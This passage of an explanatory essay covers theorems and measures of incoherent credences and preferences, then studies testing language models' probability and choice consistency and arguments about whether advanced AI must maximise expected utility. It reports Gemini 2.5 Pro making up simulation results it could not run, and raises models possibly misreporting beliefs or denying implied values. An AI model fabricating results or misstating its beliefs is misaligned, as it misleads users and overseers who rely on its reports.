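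The theorem doesn't predict what she will do when a ticket has three different outcomes. Suppose a ticket gives her the holiday if Linda is a feminist bank teller, the bicycle if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, and nothing otherwise. Her credence is 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the last. For the middle case, subtracting 0.4 from her credence of 0.3 in "bank teller" gives −0.1, which makes no sense as a weight. If we asked her directly, she might report a credence of 0.2, but then the three weights would sum to 1.3. Elliott's axioms don't settle whether she should use these weights, rescale them or do something else.

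Someone also has to specify at the start which propositions she has credences in. Elliott doubts that preferences alone could reveal this, and doesn't think they determine credences completely. Credences also respond to what people see and how they reason, while preferences reflect only how people use their credences.

Whether ordinary people satisfy the axioms is an empirical question, and Elliott claims only that they probably come close when they have time to think and the choices are simple. He also points out that even the models psychologists designed to explain departures from expected utility theory usually weight utilities by something like credences. But the Linda experiments suggest that the probabilities people state may not match the credences inferred from their bets. If 85% of people call Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but only 56% bet on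 the feminist bank teller, then presumably some people who state incoherent probabilities would bet on the bank teller. A theorem that starts from bets would assign those people credences that obey the conjunction rule.

### Coherent beliefs without coherent choices

Others have coherent beliefs and make poor choices. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, begins with a puzzle first described by Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that

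0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million),

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both, yet these people seem to understand the probabilities perfectly well. Elliott's theorem can't address the case, because one of the options has three outcomes.

People sometimes do worse. Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete gave people a choice between these two lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
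- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

Most people chose the second lottery, even though the first gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.

Neth recovers probabilities from preferences without assuming that people avoid either mistake. Like Savage, he infers which of two events, X or Y, someone thinks likelier from which she would rather bet on for the same prize. His axioms restrict only preferences of this kind. The person must prefer some outcome to another, and her choice between betting on X and on Y must not depend on the size of the prize. Her preferences between such bets must be complete and transitive. She must like a bet no more than getting its prize for certain, and no less than getting its worse outcome for certain. If she would rather bet on X than on Y, she must still prefer the bet on X when both bets also win on some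 further event that can't occur together with X or Y.

The final axiom is that she can divide the possibilities finely enough. For example, ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If she considers them equally likely, and thinks rain is more likely than any 307 of them together but less likely than any 308, her probability for rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow this range. Neth proves that, given all these axioms, exactly one probability function agrees with her comparisons.

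Because the axioms don't constrain most of a person's preferences, the probabilities can help her improve those preferences. Suppose Ann would rather win a dollar if a marble drawn from an urn is red than if it is black, so she thinks red is likelier. She must then choose between two tickets. Both pay two dollars on yellow, but one also pays a dollar on red and the other a dollar on black. Neth can advise her to choose the ticket that pays on red, even if she is inclined to choose the other. Meacham and Weisberg had complained that a norm of maximising expected utility is useless if only those who already follow it count as having credences, but Ann doesn't need to follow the norm to have probabilities in Neth's sense.

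But Neth's theorem doesn't apply to someone who would rather bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. His axioms require this person to like a prize if Linda is a non-feminist bank teller at least as much as no chance of a prize. The axioms also require the same ranking if both options also win when Linda is a feminist bank teller. The first option is then a bet on "bank teller" and the second a bet on "feminist bank teller", so the person's preference violates the axioms. Weaker axioms of the same kind wouldn't help, because Neth proves that all of them except the one about fine divisions are necessary for the person's comparisons to have the basic structure of probability.

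Elliott and Neth each relax a different half of the usual theory. Elliott allows an agent to have incoherent credences but requires it to use them consistently in simple gambles, while Neth requires coherent comparisons of probability but allows the agent to use them badly. Which theorem applies depends on the kind of mistake a person makes, and someone who makes both kinds may fit neither.

### How incoherent someone is

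A person who prices a bet on the feminist bank teller at 0.40 and a bet on the bank teller at 0.30 seems less incoherent than one who prices them at 0.90 and 0.10. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) compares such people by dividing each one's sure loss by the money that one of the two sides has to set aside to cover its bets. The division is needed because a bookie can make either person's sure loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes.

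The answer depends on whose money we count. The person judging Linda could lose 0.40 on the ticket she buys and 0.70 on the one she sells, so she would have to set aside 1.10. Her sure loss of 0.10 is about 9% of that. The bookie could lose 0.60 on the first ticket and 0.30 on the second, so he would have to set aside 0.90, and his profit is about 11% of that. *Measures of incoherence* (2002), by the same three statisticians, adds neutral measures, one of which counts both sides' money. The total is 2, the most that the two tickets could pay, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10 ÷ 2 = 0.05.

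Calculating the rate of profit from the bookie's side can give strange results. Someone with credence 1 in both a proposition and its negation will buy a ticket on each for its full value, so the bookie risks nothing and his rate of profit is infinite. The arbitrage profit in the same case is 0.5.

Another approach is to measure how far a person's credences are from being coherent, without considering bets. Linda's judge could remove the inconsistency by raising her credence in "bank teller" from 0.3 to 0.35 and lowering her credence in "feminist bank teller" from 0.4 to 0.35. If she changed each by less than 0.05, she would still rate "feminist bank teller" as likelier.

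This distance has to equal her arbitrage profit. Suppose a coherent neighbour has credences of 0.35 in both statements. By the neighbour's credences, each of the bookie's bets with Linda's judge is mispriced by 0.05 per unit of stake, so no set of bets can have an expected profit above 0.05 per unit. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one, so 0.05 is the most that any bookie can guarantee, and the two tickets in the table achieve it.

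De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove the general result that, for any finite list of credences, the arbitrage profit equals the smallest ε such that the person could become coherent by changing each credence by at most ε. The first half of the proof can go as it did for the neighbour. The second half, that some set of bets always achieves this profit, uses a standard theorem of linear programming, the study of how to maximise a sum under linear constraints. De Bona and Finger note that Robert Nau had already found similar results. For the rain bettor, ε is 0.1 because she must move both credences from 0.6 to 0.5, and she loses 0.20 on tickets with a total stake of 2, or 0.1 per unit staked.

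They also prove that if the bookie may bet up to 1 on each proposition, with no limit on the total, the largest sure loss equals the smallest possible sum of the changes. For Linda's judge, this is 0.1. They adapted this measure from one proposed by the philosopher Julia Staffel.

The two measures disagree about people who make many mistakes. Suppose someone has the same pair of credences about each of ten unrelated women, all described much as Linda was. Her arbitrage profit is still 0.05, because a bookie who spreads his stakes over all ten pairs gains no more per unit staked. But he can take 0.10 from her on each pair, so by the second measure she is ten times as incoherent as someone who misjudges only Linda. The second measure seems better for judging how incoherent a person's beliefs are as a whole, while arbitrage profit is better for comparing people whose opinions cover different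 numbers of topics.

It is harder to say which credences are at fault. Suppose someone has credence 0.51 that Linda is a feminist bank teller, 0.5 that she is a bank teller but not a feminist, and 0.8 that she is a bank teller. The first two sum to 1.01, so they are incoherent by themselves. Each of them is coherent with the 0.8, but removing the excess of 0.01 would not make all three coherent. If the person lowers the 0.51 to 0.5, the first two sum to 1, so the credence that Linda is a bank teller should also be 1. It is still 0.8, which leaves the person badly incoherent.

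De Bona and Finger use an example of this form to prove that no measure of incoherence can have all three of these properties, though each looks reasonable separately: it is zero only for coherent credences, it changes smoothly as the credences change, and it ignores any credence that doesn't belong to a smallest incoherent set. They give up the last property. The arbitrage profit is 0.07 with all three credences, since moving them to 0.44, 0.43 and 0.87 restores coherence, and 0.005 with only the first two.

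In the worst case, calculating either measure is at least as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete, but linear programming methods make it practical for lists of thousands of probabilities.

### Getting closer to coherence

A measure of incoherence is more useful if there is some reason to become less incoherent. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments compare coherent people with everyone else, so they don't show that somebody who will never be fully coherent gains anything by becoming less incoherent. De Bona and Staffel argue in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that moving towards coherence in the right way can both reduce a person's guaranteed losses and bring her credences closer to the truth, however things turn out.

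Suppose Linda's judge goes only half of the way to 0.35, so that her credences become 0.375 and 0.325. Her arbitrage profit falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Her squared distance from the truth falls too, in each of the three possible cases:

| Credences in "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" | Feminist bank teller | Bank teller, not a feminist | Not a bank teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
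| 0.375 and 0.325 | 0.846 | 0.596 | 0.246 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.245 |

She could also become coherent by lowering only her credence in "feminist bank teller", to 0.3. That would remove the sure loss, but if Linda turned out to be a feminist bank teller, the squared distance between her credences and the truth would rise from 0.85 to 0.98. Moving halfway towards any coherent credences at least halves the arbitrage profit, but only some of these moves also improve accuracy in every case.

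The guaranteed improvement can be small compared with what she would gain by thinking about the evidence. Credences of 0.35 in both statements give zero probability to Linda being a bank teller but not a feminist, which is hardly sensible. If few women like Linda work as bank tellers, the evidence might support credences of about 0.05 that she is a bank teller and 0.04 that she is a feminist bank teller. If Linda isn't a bank teller, those credences would reduce the squared distance from 0.25 to about 0.004, while moving to 0.35 would reduce it only to 0.245. The improvement isn't guaranteed, because they would do worse if Linda were a feminist bank teller. But someone with good evidence shouldn't usually choose the nearest coherent credences just because they are certain to be an improvement.

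Boris Babic raised a different objection in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). It is unclear how an incoherent person should revise her credences when she learns something. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for coherent people, is a plausible candidate, but Babic showed that it can make an incoherent person less coherent, depending on what she learns. Whether one incoherent person counts as more rational than another may then be partly a matter of luck.

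Linda's judge can illustrate the problem. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that Linda works at a bank in some job or other, and realises that all bank tellers do. If she learns that Linda works at a bank, the usual rule divides her credences in the two statements by 0.5:

Cr(feminist bank teller) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Cr(bank teller) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

The gap between her two credences has doubled, and the arbitrage profit from betting against her has gone from 0.05 to 0.1. If she learns instead that Linda doesn't work at a bank, both credences fall to zero and this incoherence disappears. She followed the same rule in both cases and reasoned equally well. Two people who started with her credences could therefore end up with very different degrees of incoherence just because they judged different women.

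This is a good reason not to judge how well someone has reasoned by how incoherent she is now. It is a weaker reason for her not to try to become more coherent. If she had first moved her credences halfway, to 0.375 and 0.325, then learning that Linda works at a bank would have taken them to 0.75 and 0.65, a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2. In this example, the partial repair halves the gap if Linda works at a bank and does no harm if she doesn't. Luck can make comparisons between people who learn different things misleading, but someone deciding whether to repair her own credences is comparing how she would respond to the same news with and without the repair.

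## Language models that give conflicting probabilities and choices

Tversky and Kahneman needed a new group of people for each version of the Linda question, but researchers can ask a single language model thousands of related questions. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions. People increasingly ask these models for probabilities, and in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether the answers are consistent with one another.

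Fifteen models each received the last 60 daily returns of a stock and were asked about its return on the next day. Returns were measured in units of the stock's usual daily variation and divided into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each question went to the model in a new session, so it couldn't see its other answers. The main test covered 100 stock-days, meaning one stock on one date, and the whole study collected 365,100 answers.

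Andrews and Sarkar then used linear programming to find the arbitrage profit from each set of answers, which doesn't require knowing what the stock did. One unusually incoherent set included these three:

| Event | Model's probability | What the bookie does |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a ticket |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a ticket |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a ticket |

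The bookie pays a total of 0.7833 for two tickets and receives 0.8167 for the third. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bookie keeps 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit of total stake. The voter who was too confident of "Red or Blue" made the same mistake.

The average arbitrage profit differed about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002067 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also measures the distance from coherence, so each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have to change by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent, and each of Mistral Small's by at most about 20 points. The models had to round to four decimal places, which could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

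Models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Some of the newer models may have seen the stock returns in their training data, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

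Most of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in GPT-OSS-120B was between answers that the model gave consistently. Chance can also produce conflicts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model's probability for rain varied between 0.55 and 0.65 between runs, its answers about rain and no rain would often fail to sum to 1, even if they did so on average. But when Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only slightly.

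### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Answers were more incoherent when the questions had more logical connections, even when the number of questions stayed the same. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B answered four questions about the range of stock A's return and four about the returns of stocks A and B together. In the first version, each joint question used a different range for A. In the second, all four used the same range for A and together covered every range for B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range for A. The average profit was 0.00097 higher in the second version. In a similar comparison with two days instead of two stocks, the increase was 0.0021, about the same as the model's average profit in the main test.

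More information could also make the answers less coherent. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but giving it the company's name, a recent headline, or an explanation of how to turn the past frequencies into a forecast reduced coherence.

Remarks unrelated to the stock, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", often had an effect too. The profit rose most when the person asking expressed optimism, or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some remarks raised the profit by an order of magnitude. One possible explanation is that the same remark accompanied every question. If it pulled each answer towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its negation would sum to more than 1.

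The incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast in forecasts of real events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They ran three tests:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.
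- Monotonicity: an event never gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.
- Normalisation: the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tried ten scenarios for each test on three models. When they asked the questions in separate chats, almost every model failed each test in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one. They counted any discrepancy, however small, as a failure, so these rates don't measure how much a bookie could win.

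They suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting shared representation to keep separate chats consistent. That fits the results, but a model can also be coherent within one chat without having a settled view. If it gave the film a 0.6 chance of reaching 95%, it could subtract that from 1 to get 0.4 for the negation without reassessing the film. In another chat it might have started with 0.3, so each chat could be coherent but disagree with the other, like the detective's fragments.

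### Predictions before and after new data

A model's current probabilities can also conflict with the ones it would give later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. The coherent detective met this condition because he expected new evidence to leave his credence at 0.9 on average.

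Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a falling barometer a probability of 0.5. Its probability for rain will go to 0.8 if the barometer falls and to 0.4 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.6. A bookie can pay the model 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, then sell it back after the reading, gaining 0.30 if the barometer falls and losing 0.10 if it doesn't. To remove the risk, the bookie also offers a bet in which the bookie pays the model 0.20 if the barometer falls and receives 0.20 if it doesn't. This bet is fair by the model's probabilities, and the bookie gains 0.10 overall either way.

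Reason and colleagues worked out how much a model can lose like this. Let D be the total variation distance between its current prediction and the average of its later ones, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Under betting rules that limit the model's liability, the largest share of its initial wealth that a bookie can take for certain is

D ÷ (1 + D).

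In the barometer example, D is 0.1, so the limit is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. This formula applies to changes over time and doesn't measure conflicts between answers a model gives at the same time.

Reason and colleagues also studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for making this choice are equivalent if the model is coherent, but they often led to different choices when it was incoherent. They describe incoherence as "a warning rather than a verdict" because how much these differences hurt performance depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

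Filbry and colleagues tested how language models revise their probabilities. In one example, Gemma 4 31B had to identify a protein from a made-up set and was told exactly how likely each measurement was for each type. After one measurement, the correct probability for the likeliest type was 0.967. The model answered 0.643 when it had to reply at once, but 0.967 when it could write out intermediate steps first. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided to run a simulation, but it had no way to run code and made up the results. Once it could run code, it got close to the right answer.

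### Training on writers who disagree

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that some incoherence between contexts comes from what developers train models to do. In the first stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to the text that actually comes next. If authors contradict each other, it should learn to predict each of them.

Suppose half of the texts about coffee are by an author who thinks it is good for the heart, and the other half are by one who thinks it isn't. The first uses a formal style 90% of the time, and the second uses an informal style 90% of the time. A perfect predictor will give "coffee is good for the heart" a probability of 0.9 after a formal opening and 0.1 after an informal one. It gives the remaining probability to the negation, so its probabilities are coherent within each context.

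But a bookie can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.10 by asking informally, sell one for 0.90 by asking formally, and make 0.80 whether or not coffee is good for the heart. In general, if the first author uses the formal style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second uses the informal style with the same probability, the bookie makes ρ on each pair of tickets. More text or a larger model wouldn't help, because this kind of training rewards exactly these probabilities and never compares the model's answers to one question across two contexts.

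Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so one could argue that the model isn't making a mistake. Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence about the writer, but replies that the style of a question is no evidence about coffee. A good adviser therefore shouldn't let style affect its answer, even though a good predictor of text should.

That reply explains why the same behaviour can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. But the theorem applies only to a perfect predictor of such texts, and developers train models further before releasing them, so the theorem doesn't prove that the released models must be incoherent.

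Dragonevskiy studied four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When all the questions had the same format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024. When the bookie could trade between questions in Russian and in English, the average profit ranged from 0.021 to 0.15 across the four models. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. The pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after seeing the data and doesn't count it as a test.

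One remedy is to penalise a model during training by the amount a bookie could win from it. In Dragonevskiy's first attempt, this worked in some runs, but in two of the four the model became more coherent and less accurate. A model can do this by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with each other but not with the facts. Adding a reward for accuracy mostly solved the problem. The average profit from trading between formats was then 0.041, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training, and the model did about as well on factual questions.

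### Choices that fit a utility function

A model with incoherent probabilities could still have orderly preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and switched the order of the options in case the order affected the answer.

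They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, allowing for some randomness. If x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. For example, if the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1), or about 0.84.

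Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

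*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that utilities can predict a model's choices between outcomes. Utilities fitted to some of the choices made by seven newer models correctly predicted 94.4% of the others on average. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows that a model has coherent values. They took 100 outcomes, mostly from the same list, and had another model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven. For example, if scientists find a treatment for a disease in the original outcome, the treatment might only relieve symptoms in a worse version and cure the disease in a better one. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes.

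A model that prefers the treatment to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the cure to that outcome. If it doesn't, its preferences form a circle like the pizza buyer's, because it prefers the cure to the treatment, the treatment to the unrelated outcome, and the unrelated outcome to the cure. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But a model's probability of choosing the ladder's outcome over an unrelated one rose or stayed the same with every improvement in only 59.5% of comparisons.

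This test is strict in that a single small dip at any of the seven steps counts as a failure, though most choices did move in the right direction. It is also lenient, because a model passes if it always or never chooses the ladder's outcome, however good or bad the version is. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, at 80.1%, but it also had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend in either direction.

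### Random variation and circular choices

Chance could also have caused some of these failures, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Ajayi and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times. A model that was equally likely to choose either outcome at every step would almost always fail, because its results would go down somewhere by luck. However, the models usually made the same choice nearly every time.

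*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish occasional errors from the lack of a fixed order. It asks models which of two moral principles is worse to violate, and tests whether a single ranking of seven principles can explain the answers. The weaker version of this hypothesis requires a model to give the answer that fits the ranking at least half of the time for each pair, and the stronger version requires at least 90%. A model that chose onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over onion, each 90% of the time, would fit neither version, however often the questions were repeated.

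A circle can also appear when a model switches at random between consistent rankings. Some researchers think language models can play many different characters. Suppose that at the start of each chat, a model adopts one of these rankings with equal probability:

- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple

Suppose a language model ranks three toppings in one of three ways, each equally likely in a new chat: onion > pineapple > mushroom, pineapple > mushroom > onion, or mushroom > onion > pineapple. Across many chats, it will choose onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion, each two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a circle, although the model's preferences are not circular within any one chat. No single utility function explains the choices, even allowing for random errors, but three utility functions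 and a rule for switching between them do. Asking a model the same questions both within one chat and across separate chats would help to distinguish this case from genuinely circular preferences.

Other studies deal with random variation by averaging or by measuring it directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines the axioms of rational choice in terms of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers, which avoids having to estimate them by repeating the same question many times. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce the averages of models' numerical judgments. Averaging removes most random variation, so this kind of inconsistency is less likely to be due to chance.

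### Testing choices with budgets

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests using representation theorems to test models systematically. Savage's theorem covers preferences between infinitely many options, which nobody could check, but economists have proved similar theorems about finite lists of choices. If a model's choices satisfy the conditions of such a theorem, some utility function explains them all, so no further test of the same choices could show them to be inconsistent.

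For example, suppose a model has 10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread. When apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it spends 10 when it could have bought the other basket for 8. If it always prefers more food to less, no utility function explains both choices. A standard index measures how serious the conflict is by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices stopped contradicting each other. The index is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 here.

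Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave tasks like this to GPT-3.5 in 2023, and that its average score was above 0.997, higher than people's in similar experiments. The tasks had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were fewer chances for a conflict. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert can make its choices less consistent. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model the same role throughout a test, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

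### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on a test of general knowledge, and found that models with higher scores had more coherent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues didn't find the same pattern. For models they tested both with and without reasoning, these are the percentages of comparisons that passed:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
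| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

With reasoning, Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, did better than either of the larger two did without it. Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Reasoning helped five of the six models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Reasoning also helped much less on some subjects. With it, models passed an average of 89% of the comparisons about lives and species, but only 43% of those about religion. Andrews regards the claim that coherence emerges with scale as contested.

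The two studies test different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues looked for preference cycles among separate outcomes, and a model can have few of these while responding inconsistently to small improvements in one outcome.

In the stock-market test, more accurate models generally gave more coherent probabilities. But GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than every newer model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some of the differences may reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

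Reasoning seems to improve consistency more reliably than model size does. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that reasoned at greater length had considerably fewer. Filbry and colleagues also found that reasoning greatly improved how models updated their probabilities.

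Larger models can also look more coherent because they are overconfident. In Dragonevskiy's tests, the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had almost no incoherence within one question format, but nearly all of their probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A model that gives 1 to one answer and 0 to its negation satisfies the addition rule whether or not the answer is right. One other model of similar size was more confident about real things than about invented ones, so not every model is overconfident in this way. A low arbitrage profit is more impressive when the model's probabilities are not all close to 0 or 1.

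### Whether the answers are the model's beliefs

All the probabilities so far are answers to questions, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that they may not correspond to any "true" beliefs. The Linda experiments raised a similar doubt about whether people's stated probabilities match their bets. It isn't even clear that the number a language model writes affects anything else it does.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state can account for their decisions. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate chat, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They made no assumptions about how much weight the model gave each kind of mistake.

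If a model's stated probability is the belief that guides its decision, it should reflect everything the model has worked out about the patient's condition. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses the condition in only some of them. If half of the diagnosed patients have the condition and only a fifth of the others do, the model's decisions must have used information that its stated probabilities did not reflect.

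Yamin and colleagues found signs, for every model in each of four medical tasks, that the stated probability left out some of the information behind the model's decision. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who had the condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The stronger models' probabilities were therefore fairly good but incomplete summaries of what guided their decisions. Random variation may explain part of the reduction in error. If a model's stated probability varies from chat to chat, its decision can add information that a single stated probability lacks, even if the same underlying estimate produced both.

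Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions changed in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and the results were consistent with such a change in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities. A model's probability for a condition often differed from the average of the probabilities it gave after learning another fact about the patient. So a probability can guide a model's decisions even if it doesn't fit with the model's other probabilities.

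A model that passed both tests would behave just like some roughly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities. But a sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its beliefs, so passing wouldn't prove that it believed those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues noticed a related problem with preferences. They found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, but say that it may deny this when asked directly.

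A more complete test would infer both probabilities and utilities from a model's choices alone. Andrews describes a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that provides such a test. In this test, the model repeatedly divides a budget between assets that each pay out in only one situation, such as rain or no rain, at prices that vary from round to round. The theorem determines whether all of the model's choices can be explained by one probability function and one utility function in which each extra unit of money is worth no more than the last. If they can, one could compare those probabilities with the ones the model states. In August 2026, Andrews could find no study that had tried this test on a language model.

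## An advanced AI with conflicting preferences

The conflicting preferences of today's language models may not last. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggested in 2007 and 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because others could otherwise exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument from 2015 onwards. If they are right, we can partly predict how such systems will choose before anyone builds them.

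In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales split the argument into three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that breaks any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms will accept some series of trades that is sure to cost it something it values.
- Avoidance: advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

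Given the representation theorem, the first two premises imply that advanced AI will be an as-if maximiser. The third explains why this would matter. Bales rejects all three, although he thinks weaker versions may be true.

### An AI that refuses a risk

Nobody has found an argument that an agent can be exploited for violating continuity, the axiom that implies that a small enough risk of disaster is worth taking for a modest gain. Suppose an AI runs a nuclear power station. It prefers full output to reduced output and reduced output to a meltdown. It violates continuity because it also prefers reduced output to full output with any risk of a meltdown, however small.

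If the AI values the difference between full and reduced output at £10,000 a day, it will pay almost £10,000 to remove a one-in-ten risk of a meltdown at full output, and just as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The payment looks extravagant, but it isn't a sure loss, because it might prevent a meltdown.

He doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid it. An AI designed to reduce suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price for any reduction in its probability, however small. A fraudster could then offer to prevent such suffering for £100. But the AI would have to consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, so it might well refuse.

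We can still describe the power station's AI mathematically, with two utility functions in order of priority. It minimises the probability of a meltdown first and considers output only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires giving up both continuity and completeness. A non-Archimedean theory allows for cases where no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. In practice, almost everything the AI does will change the probability of a meltdown slightly, so ties would be rare and output would hardly ever matter.

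Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. That is reasonable in a model, but the assumption then needs a justification other than the threat of exploitation.

### Gaps in an AI's preferences

Completeness has caused more argument. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they might still have no preference, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same number as the egg both with and without the dollar, while the egg with the dollar would need a higher number than the egg alone.

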